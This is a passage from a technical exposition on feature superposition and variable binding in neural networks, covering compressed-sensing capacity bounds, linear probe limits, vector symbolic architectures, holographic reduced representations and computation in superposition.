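The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Smolensky's formula for self-addressing unbinding has the same form, with fillers in place of the numbers zⱼ.

Cosines between random directions are typically about 1/√d in size and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The interference from k active features with values of 1 or −1 therefore has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.035 for five features, 0.11 for 50 and 0.35 for 500. If all 28,000 features in a set were active, the standard deviation would be 2.6, more than twice the signal. The directions are equally close to orthogonal in each case, so whether the readout works depends on how many features are active.

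Even the best possible packing can fail when several features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane at 120° to each other, which is as far apart as three directions can be. If values can't be negative and only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are minus half its value, so replacing negative readings with zero recovers all three values exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so three equally active features produce the same activity as none, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

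### Compressed sensing

To rule out such collisions, we need a condition on whole groups of directions. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced one called restricted isometry. For each group size s, the constant δₛ is the smallest number such that

(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖c₁a₁ + … + cₛaₛ‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

for every group of s directions and every list of coefficients c. A small δₛ means that any s of the directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular, even though the whole set cannot be. For directions of length 1, δ₂ is the coherence, so a packing controls only the first of these constants. The three directions in the plane have a δ₂ of ½ and a δ₃ of 1.

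If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, the activity determines which k features are active and what their values are. Suppose two different lists of values, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activity. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would give an activity of zero. But by the left-hand inequality, such a list gives zero activity only if all its entries are zero, which would make the two original lists identical.

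Finding the right list is harder. Trying every combination of 50 features out of 28,000 would mean checking about 10^158 of them. Candes and Tao instead use ℓ1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit. It chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activity. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

A small example shows why ℓ1 minimisation favours sparse lists. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activity is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone produces this activity with a value of 1. The first two produce it with values of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Any mixture of these two solutions has a sum between 1 and 1.4, so ℓ1 minimisation gives the third feature alone. Minimising the sum of squares would instead spread the activity over all three features, with values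 of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

Candes and Tao proved that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every list of k values exactly if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is less than ¼. Random directions meet this condition when d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k). This follows from a counting argument like the one for packings. For a single group of 3k random directions, the probability that some combination has a length outside the allowed range shrinks exponentially with d, once d is a large enough multiple of k. There are at most (em/3k)^(3k) groups, and the logarithm of that number is of order k log(m/k). A large enough multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions therefore makes it unlikely that any group has such a combination.

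The constants from this argument are very pessimistic. For 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, Candes and Tao's theorem guarantees recovery of only one active feature. In their experiments with this ratio of features to dimensions, recovery was exact as long as fewer than about 17% of the features were active, which would be about 1,400 of the 8,192.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, used geometry to find the exact constants for random directions. The lists of values whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a polytope, a many-dimensional version of the octahedron, which the layer's directions project into d dimensions. ℓ1 minimisation recovers a set of active features with given signs if and only if the corresponding face of the polytope is still a face after the projection. When d is half of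 m and both are large, nearly all faces remain faces up to k = 0.385d, and all of them do up to k = 0.089d. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, ℓ1 minimisation can therefore recover nearly all sets of up to about 1,576 active features, and every set of up to about 366.

When m is much larger than d, the number of dimensions needed approaches

- 2k ln(m/d) for nearly all sets of k features, and
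- 2ek ln(m/(d√π)) for every set of k features.

Extending the guarantee to every set of active features reduces the number that can be active at once by a factor of about e (2.718). For d = 4,096 dimensions and k = 100 active features, the first formula gives a limit of about 3 × 10^12 features and the second about 14 million, although the second overestimates somewhat at realistic sizes.

Solving the first formula for m gives d · exp(0.5 d/k). The exponent is 0.693 d/k in the counting bound for binary units and 0.368 d/k for the random receptors of coarse-coded memories. ℓ1 minimisation comes fairly close to the counting bound at k = 100, where the bound allows 8 × 10^13 features. It can also exceed the bound, because its units have graded activities and can each carry more than one bit. For example, with 28,000 features, the exact threshold of ℓ1 minimisation for typical sets is about 880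 active features, while 4,096 binary units could distinguish sets of at most about 585.

Without noise, Donoho and Tanner note, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if the decoder can search through all sets. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, showed that the logarithm becomes unavoidable once recovery has to be stable. Real inputs are rarely exactly sparse, so they require the decoder's total error to be at most C times the total size of everything outside the k largest values. Their proof for a fixed set of directions is another counting argument:

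1. Choose many sets of k features, any two of which differ in at least k places. About (m/k)^(k/2) such sets exist when m is much larger than k.
2. Surround each set's list of values with a small cloud of disturbed versions. If the activities for two clouds overlapped, the decoder would have to return one answer close to both sets, which is impossible.
3. The clouds therefore occupy separate regions of the d-dimensional space. They all fit into a region of the same shape that is 4 + 2C times as wide, so there are at most (4 + 2C)^d of them.

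This is the counting bound again, with 4 + 2C distinguishable levels per dimension instead of two. Using a different method, Do Ba and colleagues proved that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are also necessary if the directions are random and the decoder may fail on any given input a quarter of the time.

A layer could avoid the logarithm by storing a list of the k active features and their values, which takes about 2k numbers. But a sum of fixed directions cannot produce such a list, and the list is less robust to error. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a small error in a stored index picks out a different feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes the recovered values only slightly.

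### One linear probe for each feature

A neuron in the next layer cannot solve a linear program. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs if each feature has one linear readout, or probe, that must be accurate to within ε on every input with at most k active features.

Their upper bound follows from a packing. If every cosine is smaller than ε/k, then k active features cause interference of less than k · ε/k = ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions achieve this when d is of order k² log m / ε². The factor k² appears because the tolerance for each pair has to shrink as 1/k, and the dimension of a random packing grows with the inverse square of its tolerance.

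The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. It says that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and the proof works by contradiction:

1. Arrange the inner products of all m probes with all m directions in a table. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d. Call two features an interfering pair if the probe of one responds to the direction of the other by more than ε/k.
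2. Alon's bound says that a table with a large diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line for each interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every group of this size contains a line must have many lines, enough that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features.
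4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with just those k features active gives that probe interference of more than ε.

The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. For ε = ½, m must exceed 20k³, which is 2,500 features for k = 5 and 2.5 million for k = 50. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in loads of order log m. The theorem also leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not give a limit for a layer of a particular size.

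Restricted isometry also shows where the extra factor of k comes from. For one feature and a group of k others with values of 1 or −1, Candes and Tao's inequalities limit the interference to δₖ₊₁ · √k. To keep a single probe's interference within ε by this bound, δₖ₊₁ must be at most ε/√k, whereas ℓ1 minimisation works as long as the constants stay below a fixed value, whatever k is. The dimension that random directions need grows as 1/δ², so the probe's stricter requirement multiplies k log(m/k) by another k/ε².

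Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly changes the lower bound. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1 and require only that each probe's output be above some threshold when its feature is present and below it otherwise. They again find that d must be of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). They state this for k below √m, although the step that uses Alon's bound requires m to be larger than about 4k³. An increasing activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never reverses the order of two weighted sums, so if it separates the inputs with a feature from those without, a threshold on the weighted sum alone does too.

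Several layers in succession can compute more than a single probe can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative methods of sparse recovery, which repeatedly estimate the active features, subtract their contribution and use what remains to correct the estimate. A network could therefore store features that no single probe can read.

### Probes that differ from the directions they read

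The probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Smolensky's unbinding vectors are probes of this kind, and they recovered Mary and John exactly even though the cosine between their roles was 0.6.

Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues show that this barely constrains the feature directions. They start with a nearly perpendicular set c₁, …, cₘ and two further directions a* and b*, nearly perpendicular to the set and to each other. Feature i gets the direction cᵢ + λa* and the probe cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, but the cosine between a feature's direction and its own probe is only about 0.1. The probes still work because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular.

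This arrangement raises the bound on each unwanted overlap by a factor of (1 + λ)², or 16, so the proof requires 256 times as many dimensions. It also needs vectors of length √10. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and probes have a length of at most 1 and the error is close to zero, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Two features with similar directions can therefore be easy to tell apart, but this requires longer vectors.

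### Every input or most inputs

The k² in these theorems comes from inputs whose active features all interfere with one probe in the same direction. Among 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nine closest to a given feature are typically enough to produce interference above ½. The 50 closest produce about 2.5, while a random 50 produce only about 0.11 because most of their contributions cancel.

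Vompa derives a guarantee for this typical case. Fix a set of k active features and draw all directions at random. Each active feature adds an amount with mean 0 and variance of at most 1/d to the reading of feature i, so the variance of the interference is at most k/d. The argument behind Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr(|interference| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)).

Adding up this probability over all m features shows that every reading is within ε, except with probability P, if

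d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/P).

The number of dimensions d needed for k active features grows with k instead of k², and a weighted sum is enough to read each feature. Independent noise in the activity adds its variance to the interference variance, k/d, so the readout can tolerate less interference when there is more noise.

For d = 4,096 and ε = ½, the typical case allows ten times as many active features as the worst case for the same total number of features. In the worst case with k = 5, every cosine has to be below 0.1, and the simple guarantee for random packings gives exp(dε²/(4k²)) = exp(10.24), or about 28,000 features. In the typical case, exp(dε²/(2k)) gives the same total with k = 50.

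At that load, however, the probability bound for the whole set is about 2, which guarantees nothing. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. A tolerance of ½ is about 4.5 standard deviations, and Vompa's normal approximation gives about 0.18 readings per input that are off by more than ½, so roughly one input in six contains such an error. Only about half of these errors would make an absent feature look present or a present one look absent, since an absent feature looks present only if the interference is positive. Vompa's inequality requires reducing the load to 32 to bring the failure probability down to 1%.

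Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of dimensions (64 to 512), features (512 to 4,096) and load (2 to 24). The observed failure rate approached the normal approximation as failures became rare, and rare failures are the case that matters for a reliable readout.

Designed packings hold far more than 28,000 features in the worst case. The Reed–Solomon patterns have cosines of at most 6/64, so five active features cause interference of at most 30/64. The Kerdock directions have cosines of at most 1/64, so they work for every input with up to 31 active features. The table compares such packings with Vompa's guarantee for random directions.

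| Features active together (k), for d = 4,096 and ε = ½ | Features readable on every input, with designed directions | Features readable with a 1% chance of any error, with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 × 10^12 | about 10^42 |
| 10 | 16.8 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 660 million |
| 31 | 8.4 million | 74,000 |
| 50 | between 4,096 and about 7,000 | no gain over 4,096 perpendicular directions |

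With k = 31 active features, the designed directions hold more features than the random ones and never fail. Above k = 31, they lose this worst-case guarantee. A guarantee for 50 active features requires cosines of at most 0.01, and the Welch bound allows at most 6,936 directions with cosines that small.

The condition on the cosines is sufficient but not necessary, because a feature could have one or two closer neighbours and still have a total interference of less than ½. Shi and colleagues stress that a limit on when this condition can hold is not by itself a limit on linear readouts.

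In this example, though, the extra freedom helps very little. If values can be anything from −1 to 1, the absolute values of any 50 of a probe's unwanted responses must add up to at most ½. With several thousand features, the sum of the squares of all the probe's unwanted responses is then no larger than it would be if each response were 0.01. The argument behind the Welch bound uses only this sum of squares, and it also works for probes that differ from the feature directions. Allowing for small errors in the strength of the signal, it limits any linear readout to about 7,000 features at k = 50. A linear readout of 28,000 features at that load can therefore work for most inputs but not all.

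### What "most inputs" means in a network

Vompa's probability is over random draws of the directions, but the directions in a trained network are fixed. The result still applies if the active sets are random instead. If each set fails with probability 1% over the draw of directions, then on average 1% of all sets fail, so at least nine out of ten draws produce directions that fail on at most 10% of the sets.

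Specific constructions also have typical-case guarantees. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) analyses a family of directions with a coherence of exactly 1/√d. For most inputs with k active features, where k is at most of order d/log d, a single comparison of each inner product with a threshold identifies the active features, provided that none is much weaker than the average. The worst-case argument for the same directions covers only k up to order √d.

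Whether a linear readout appears to work also depends on how accuracy is measured. Shi and colleagues show that if m features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout leaves an average of (m − d)/m of their variance unexplained. For 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions that is 85%, however sparse the features are. With 50 features active at a time, each feature is present in only about 0.18% of inputs, so its variance is small, and the variance of the interference is nearly seven times as large. Yet applying a threshold of ½ to the same weighted sums separates present features from absent ones reliably enough to explain more than 99% of the variance.

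The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, each present independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature for any p, but two ReLU units, one for each sign, explain a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99% at p = 0.01. They are wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. An activation function can therefore greatly improve accuracy on sparse inputs, although it barely raises the number of features that probes can tell apart on every input. If a probe explains little of a feature's variance, that is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent the feature.

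The typical case also assumes that which features are active is unrelated to their directions, but in language the two are often related. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, so each strengthens the reading of the other. Shi and colleagues add that features which rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Interference on ordinary text could then be lower than the estimate of √(k/d), or could even help. But a text about Christmas in July would still tend to raise the reading for "December".

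## Storing bindings without multiplying the dimensions

A binding such as "Mary is the agent" is a feature, so it can have its own direction. An exact tensor product needs one dimension for every filler-role pair to make the directions for all bindings linearly independent. With 1,000 fillers and 100 roles, that is 100,000 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular directions need far fewer dimensions if only a few bindings are present at a time.

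Vompa's typical-case guarantee shows how many. F fillers and R roles make F·R possible bindings. Leaving aside a term for the probability of failure, k of them can be present together if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(F·R) = (2k/ε²) · (ln F + ln R).

The logarithm turns the product of the two numbers into a sum. For ten bindings and a tolerance of ½, the formula gives 80 × (6.91 + 4.61), or about 921 dimensions. Doubling the number of fillers adds 55 dimensions to this code and 100,000 to the exact one.

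By the normal approximation, about 8% of structures would still have at least one false binding with 921 dimensions. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% requires 1,345 dimensions. At that failure rate, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can hold 30 bindings.

An exact code can use far fewer than 100,000 units if each role has only one filler. A slot of ten on/off units can hold any of 1,000 fillers, so 100 roles need only 1,000 units. Packed directions need fewer dimensions than slots when most roles are empty. With a million roles, such as the positions in a deep tree, the slots would need ten million units, but ten packed bindings need only about 2,080 dimensions.

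Packing is inexact, because every reading contains some interference. It also gives up the ability to store all the bindings at once. The exact code can represent any combination of bindings in 100,000 dimensions, but for about 744 bindings, the guarantee for packed directions requires more dimensions than that.

A third problem with unrelated pair directions is that they discard the structure that bindings share. The directions for "Mary is the agent" and "Mary is the patient" have nothing in common, so what a network learns about one does not carry over to the other. The network also has no general operation for finding the agent, so it needs a separate readout for each of the 100,000 pairs, which takes about 134 million weights. Computing each pair's direction from a vector for the filler and a vector for the role solves this problem.

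### Packed fillers times packed roles

One way to do this is to pack the fillers into *a* dimensions and the roles into *b* dimensions, and take tensor products as before. In compressed sensing, the Kronecker product of two matrices is the matrix whose columns are the tensor products of each column of one with each column of the other. According to *Physics-guided Deep Unfolding Network for Enhanced Kronecker Compressive sensing* (2025), its coherence is the larger of the two factors' coherences, because bindings that share a role are as similar as their fillers. A single factor with high coherence therefore gives the product high coherence, however low the coherences of the others (*Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems*, 2009).

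Kerdock codes give 2,112 directions in 64 dimensions with cosines of at most 1/8. Using them for both fillers and roles gives about 4.5 million bindings in 4,096 dimensions. A direct packing in the same space holds 8.4 million directions with cosines of at most 1/64. The two counts are within a factor of two, but the worst-case guarantee covers 31 active features for the direct packing and only three for the bindings.

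The bound of three covers the worst case, in which every active binding shares a role or a filler with a false binding. If no role or filler occurs twice in a structure, the false binding shares its role with at most one active binding and its filler with at most one other. Each of those two adds at most 1/8 to the reading, and each of the rest adds at most 1/64, so the total stays below ½ for up to 17 bindings.

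Shared roles also limit more powerful decoders. According to *Hierarchical restricted isometry property for Kronecker product measurements* (2018), a Kronecker product satisfies restricted isometry for k active features only if each of its factors does. This is because all k bindings might have the same role, leaving only the filler vectors to distinguish them. With 64 entries per filler, any 65 bindings of one role are linearly dependent, so no decoder can recover every combination of 33 or more bindings of arbitrary strengths. Otherwise, 4,096 dimensions would allow up to 2,048 bindings in the absence of noise.

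*On the Restricted Isometry Property of Kronecker-structured Matrices* (He and Joseph, 2024) shows that random factors satisfy the condition when the smaller factor has on the order of k · ln(max{F, R}) dimensions. The tensor product then has on the order of k² · (ln(max{F, R}))² dimensions, while unrelated directions need only k times a logarithm.

The Kronecker product saves storage and makes it possible to unbind a role with a linear operation. With 64 entries for each filler and role, the example of 1,000 fillers and 100 roles takes 70,400 numbers to specify. Giving each of the 100,000 bindings an unrelated direction in 4,096 dimensions would take about 410 million.

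### Keeping only the diagonal

A network can also keep only part of a tensor product. Touretzky and Hinton's memory for triples, for example, keeps only the diagonal of a three-way tensor product, which is one entry in every four million. Each letter in a given position has a pattern of about 480 of the memory's 2,000 units, and the pattern for a triple is the element-wise product of three such patterns.

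Element-wise products of on/off patterns quickly lose active units as more patterns are multiplied. Two letters in different positions share about 115 active units, three share 28, and four would share about seven. Vectors with entries of 1 and −1 avoid this because their products also have entries of 1 and −1. Vector symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, use these and other codes to represent symbols as long random vectors and combine them without changing the number of dimensions.

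Multiplying the structure's vector by a role vector unbinds that role's filler. Because multiplying an entry by the same sign twice leaves it unchanged, the result is the exact filler plus one random-looking vector for each other binding. With ten bindings, these extra vectors add up to an error about three times as long as the filler. In 1,345 dimensions the right filler can still be found, because it scores about 1 and a typical wrong filler scores between −0.09 and 0.09.

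Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, prove that the pair directions stay nearly perpendicular. The product of independent random signs is itself a random sign, so the cosine between two bindings with different roles is again an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over all pairs of bindings, the probability that any such cosine exceeds μ is at most

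F²R² · exp(−dμ²/2).

The number of dimensions therefore depends on ln F + ln R, although only F + R vectors are random. For the typical case, Thomas and colleagues derive the same bound as Vompa.

That bound also holds for bindings if each role has at most one filler. Each binding then has its own role vector, so the signs that interfere with a reading are independent. The 1,345 dimensions for ten bindings are therefore enough for element-wise products too, and the code needs about 1.5 million stored numbers instead of 134 million.

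### When bindings share their parts

The signs are no longer independent if the same vectors occur in several bindings. Suppose a structure binds A with B, B with C, and A with C. Multiplying the three binding vectors gives 1 in every entry, because each symbol occurs twice. The three entries at any position therefore add up to 3 or −1, whereas independent entries could also add up to 1 or −3. The variance of the sum is still 3, but large errors can be more common than for independent signs.

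Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, deal with this by treating symbols as points of a graph and bindings as lines between them. They bound how many dimensions are needed for the squared length of a sum of bindings to give the number of bindings to within a fraction ε. Unrelated random directions need on the order of ε^−2 · log(1/P) dimensions, where P is the probability of failure. For any pairwise bindings, they prove that ε^−2 · (log(k/(εP)))^3 is enough. For products of j symbols, the power of the logarithm rises to j + 1, and a constant factor also grows rapidly with j. These are upper bounds, so bindings that share symbols may need fewer dimensions. The bound for pairs grows only as the cube of a logarithm in k, and it does not depend on the number of possible bindings.

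Clarkson and colleagues also consider a version that rounds each entry of the sum to 1 or −1, so the layer stores one bit per dimension. If each role occurs only once, the number of dimensions needed to test whether a binding is present is still proportional to k times a logarithm. The counting bound for ten out of 100,000 possible bindings is 145 binary units.

A network has to add all the vectors before it rounds the sum. If it instead rounds after adding each one, the result agrees with the oldest of r vectors in a fraction ½ + 1/2^r of its entries. For ten vectors, that is 50.1%, barely above chance. Adding all ten before rounding raises the agreement to about 62%.

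### Circular convolution

Plate's holographic reduced representations use the whole tensor product instead of its diagonal, but add its entries together in groups. Arrange the products of a role c and a filler x in a square grid, and sum along the diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. Each of the d diagonals gives one number, so the binding has as many entries as its parts. This operation is called circular convolution. For three dimensions, the entries are

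- t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂.

To recover the filler's first entry, Plate computes c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂, which equals

(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) · x₀ + (c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₂c₀) · (x₁ + x₂).

If the entries are random with mean zero and variance 1/d, the squares add up to about 1 and the mixed products average zero. The same sum with the indices of t shifted recovers the other entries, an operation called circular correlation.

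The mixed products remain, however. In d dimensions, each recovered entry of the filler also includes contributions from the other d − 1 entries, and their sum has about the same variance as the entry itself. Even with a single binding, the error is therefore about as long as the filler, while element-wise multiplication by signs avoids this error.

An exact inverse exists for almost every role vector, but Plate found it less useful than the approximate one. Circular convolution multiplies the Fourier components of the two vectors, so the exact inverse divides by the role's components. Dividing by a small component greatly amplifies any noise, including the other bindings in the sum. Plate's solution is to choose role vectors whose Fourier components all have size 1. The approximate inverse of such a vector is exact, so a single binding returns its filler without error.

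In all other cases the result needs cleaning up. A separate clean-up memory stores every item the system might need and returns the one closest to the noisy vector. Plate notes that the sum of bindings therefore only has to contain enough information to recognise its items. Specifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 items takes slightly less than 60 bits, which a vector of 512 numbers can easily store. The clean-up memory holds most of the information about each item's vector.

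Plate simulated this for short sentences with 512-dimensional vectors. He made the vectors for people similar by giving them shared components for "being" and "person". Extracting the agent of "Mark ate the fish" gave a vector whose inner product was 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. Plate calculated that, averaged over random choices of the vectors, the right person would have the largest inner product with a probability of at least 99.6% against three other people and 98.4% against 100.

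The same 512 dimensions also held "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", in which the whole first sentence fills a role. Mark's binding is then a product of three vectors, which would need 134 million dimensions as a full tensor product. Extracting Mark directly gave inner products of 0.27 with Mark and 0.23 with Paul, too close to tell them apart reliably. Extracting the inner sentence, cleaning it up and then extracting its agent gives stronger results, but the clean-up memory has to contain the inner sentence as an item.

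For k pairs, M items in the clean-up memory and a probability q of any error, Plate's numerical solutions fit

d ≈ 4.5 · (k + 0.7) · ln(M / (30q⁴)).

With ten pairs, 1,100 items and a 1% chance of error, Plate's formula gives about 1,060 dimensions. This is below the 1,345 from Hoeffding's inequality because Plate uses normal distributions and the best threshold instead of ½. Plate fitted the formula for up to 14 pairs, so its estimate of about 40 pairs in 4,096 dimensions is an extrapolation.

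Unlike a tensor product, circular convolution also loses the order of its factors, so the agent of the object and the object of the agent get the same role vector. Plate suggests using different role vectors for each verb, or rearranging the entries of one factor before convolving.

### Binding as compressed sensing

*Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) shows that element-wise binding is a form of compressed sensing. Suppose x is a sum of a few feature directions with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and y is a similar sum with strengths b₁, b₂ and so on. The element-wise product of x and y is then a sum over pairs of features, where each term is the element-wise product of the pair's two directions, multiplied by the strength aᵢbⱼ. These strengths are the entries of the tensor product of the two lists. If each list has K nonzero entries out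 of M, the tensor product has K² out of M², and the d-dimensional element-wise product of x and y is a compressed measurement of it.

A small vector can replace a large tensor product without losing information because the tensor product is mostly zeros, so ℓ1 minimisation may recover it exactly. Frady and colleagues tested the condition for recovery numerically with random codebooks. In their example, about 40 dimensions were enough to recover the individual sparse lists, but recovering their tensor products took about 140. Fewer would have been needed if each pair had an unrelated random direction instead of one built from parts. Sparse recovery also fails abruptly when there are too few dimensions, whereas simple inner products get worse gradually.

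Element-wise binding works poorly when the vectors are sparse, because few of their active units coincide. Frady and colleagues recommend sparse block codes, which divide the layer into blocks with one active unit each. For example, a layer of 4,096 units can be divided into 64 blocks, each with units numbered from 0 to 63. Binding a filler to a role adds the numbers of their active units in each block and subtracts 64 from any sum over 63. If the filler's active unit in a block is 10 and the role's is 60, the binding's is 6. Subtracting the role's numbers from the binding's, and adding 64 to any negative result, recovers the filler exactly. The binding has 64 active units, the same number as the filler and the role.

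In experiments that compared several ways of binding sparse vectors, block codes retained the most information after unbinding. Allowing only one active unit per block reduces the number of possible patterns from about 2^471 to 2^384, which hardly matters. Interference is similar to that in dense codes, since the cosine between two random block patterns has a standard deviation of about 1/64, the same as for random signs in 4,096 dimensions. However, the mean cosine is 1/64 instead of zero, so the threshold for detecting a binding has to rise with the number of bindings present.

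### Binding in trained networks

A layer could use these codes, but training may produce others. In an early experiment, O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about two objects on a 4 by 4 grid, such as where one object was relative to the other. Many hidden units learned to respond to combinations of object features, locations and relations, as in a coarse conjunctive code, while others responded to locations or object features alone. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network was about 95% correct on familiar objects in new places.

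O'Reilly and Busby call this code highly efficient because it has far fewer units than there are inputs. But each input contained only two objects, and 16 bits are enough to distinguish all 62,400 inputs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks can learn to bind than of how many bindings they can hold.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of binding mechanisms, reports mixed evidence for tensor products and their compressed versions. McCoy and coauthors found in 2018 that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, may reproduce structures related to tensor products. A 2022 study looked for such mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with largely negative results.

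Wattenberg and Viégas consider another mechanism that is more natural for transformers. It gives each role a matrix instead of a vector, and represents the pair (x, y) by Ax + By. If A and B are random rotations, the directions for a feature in the two roles are nearly perpendicular, so the load and the logarithms are the same as for other packed pairs. Element-wise multiplication and circular convolution by a fixed role vector are special cases in which the matrix has d free numbers instead of d². Attention layers similarly multiply vectors from other positions by matrices and add the results, but the matrices of individual attention heads have low rank, and nothing guarantees that different heads write in nearly perpendicular directions.

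If networks bind this way, a method that searches their activity for features will find the same concept once for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features. With 1,000 fillers and 100 roles, a complete list would have 100,000 entries, many of them too rare to find. Feature lists from real models do contain near-duplicates, such as separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in texts about poetry, but these could have other causes. As a stronger test, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features to their supposed copies.

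Transformers can also avoid storing a binding in a single vector because they keep a separate vector for every token. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that some language models mark tokens that belong together. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe the finding, a low-rank matrix extracts a kind of tag from each token's vector, and the model treats two tokens as bound if their tags are similar. In a text about a green square and a red circle, "green" and "square" would have one tag and "red" and "circle" another.

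The tags have no fixed meaning and only need to differ from the others in the same text, so the number of dimensions they need depends on how many groups are present, not on how many fillers or roles the model can represent. If tags were random directions in a 64-dimensional subspace, the closest two of 20 would typically have a cosine of about 0.36, which is low enough to tell them apart easily if there is little noise. However, no weighted sum of one token's activity can show what that token is bound to. The model has to compare two tokens, which attention can do with an inner product, and a search for features in single vectors could miss the binding.

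## Computing with more features than neurons

A layer stores a feature by giving it a direction, and random directions are easy to choose. Combining features such as "Mary is the agent" and "the verb is 'see'" into a new feature is harder, because the network needs weights that specify the operation, and two layers of d units have only d² weights between them. The new feature also picks up interference from the other active features, and the next layer adds more.

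### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to compute in superposition. They trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), giving each feature its own neurons would take two per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When most features were active at once, each neuron in the trained networks handled a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons handled several features.

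Shi and colleagues describe one way these networks controlled interference. Suppose a neuron receives the input 2a + ½b, then adds half of its activity to the output for |a| and twice its activity to the output for |b|. If b = 1 and a = 0, the outputs receive ¼ and 1, so the interference is small. If a = 1 and b = 0, they receive 1 and 4, although the output for |b| should be 0. A second neuron that responds to a can subtract 4 or more from that output, and the output's ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

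### All pairwise ANDs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the larger task of computing the AND of every pair of m on/off features. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x + y − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair of 28,000 features would take about 392 million neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's activity is then one less than the number of its active inputs, or zero if none are active.

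For example, let each of 4,096 neurons connect to each of 28,000 features with probability 1/8. Feature A then connects to about 512 neurons, about 64 of those also connect to B, and about eight of the 64 also connect to a third feature C. The readout for "A and B" is the average activity of the 64 shared neurons. With three features active, there are three cases:

1. If A, B and C are active, each of the 64 neurons has an activity of at least 1, and the eight connected to C have an activity of 2. The average is about 1.13.
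2. If A, C and D are active but B is not, a shared neuron stays off unless it also connects to C or D. The average is about 0.25.
3. If neither A nor B is active, a shared neuron turns on only if it connects to at least two of the three active features. The average is below 0.05.

The readout for a true AND is always at least 1, so a threshold just below 1 detects every true AND. For a typical input, the chance that any of the 392 million readouts gives a false positive is far below one in a billion. False readings grow as more features become active, and with nine active features their average in the second case reaches 1.

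The theorem itself is much weaker at realistic sizes because it needs on the order of log⁸ m / ε² neurons. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸ m alone is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms.

This version gives every input feature its own input line. If the inputs are packed into d dimensions, each neuron has to read its features from a sum of directions, and the errors add up. A neuron connected to a fraction p of the features reads pm of them, each with an error of about √(k/d), so its total error is about √(pmk/d). In the example that is 1.6, which is larger than the difference the neuron has to detect. The fraction p cannot be much smaller than 1/√d, because pairs of features would then share no neurons. For a fixed load, m must therefore stay below the order of d^1.5, so d must be at least of order m^(2/3). This agrees with the abstract of Hänni and colleagues'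 paper, although their theorem for a single layer gives the smaller √m.

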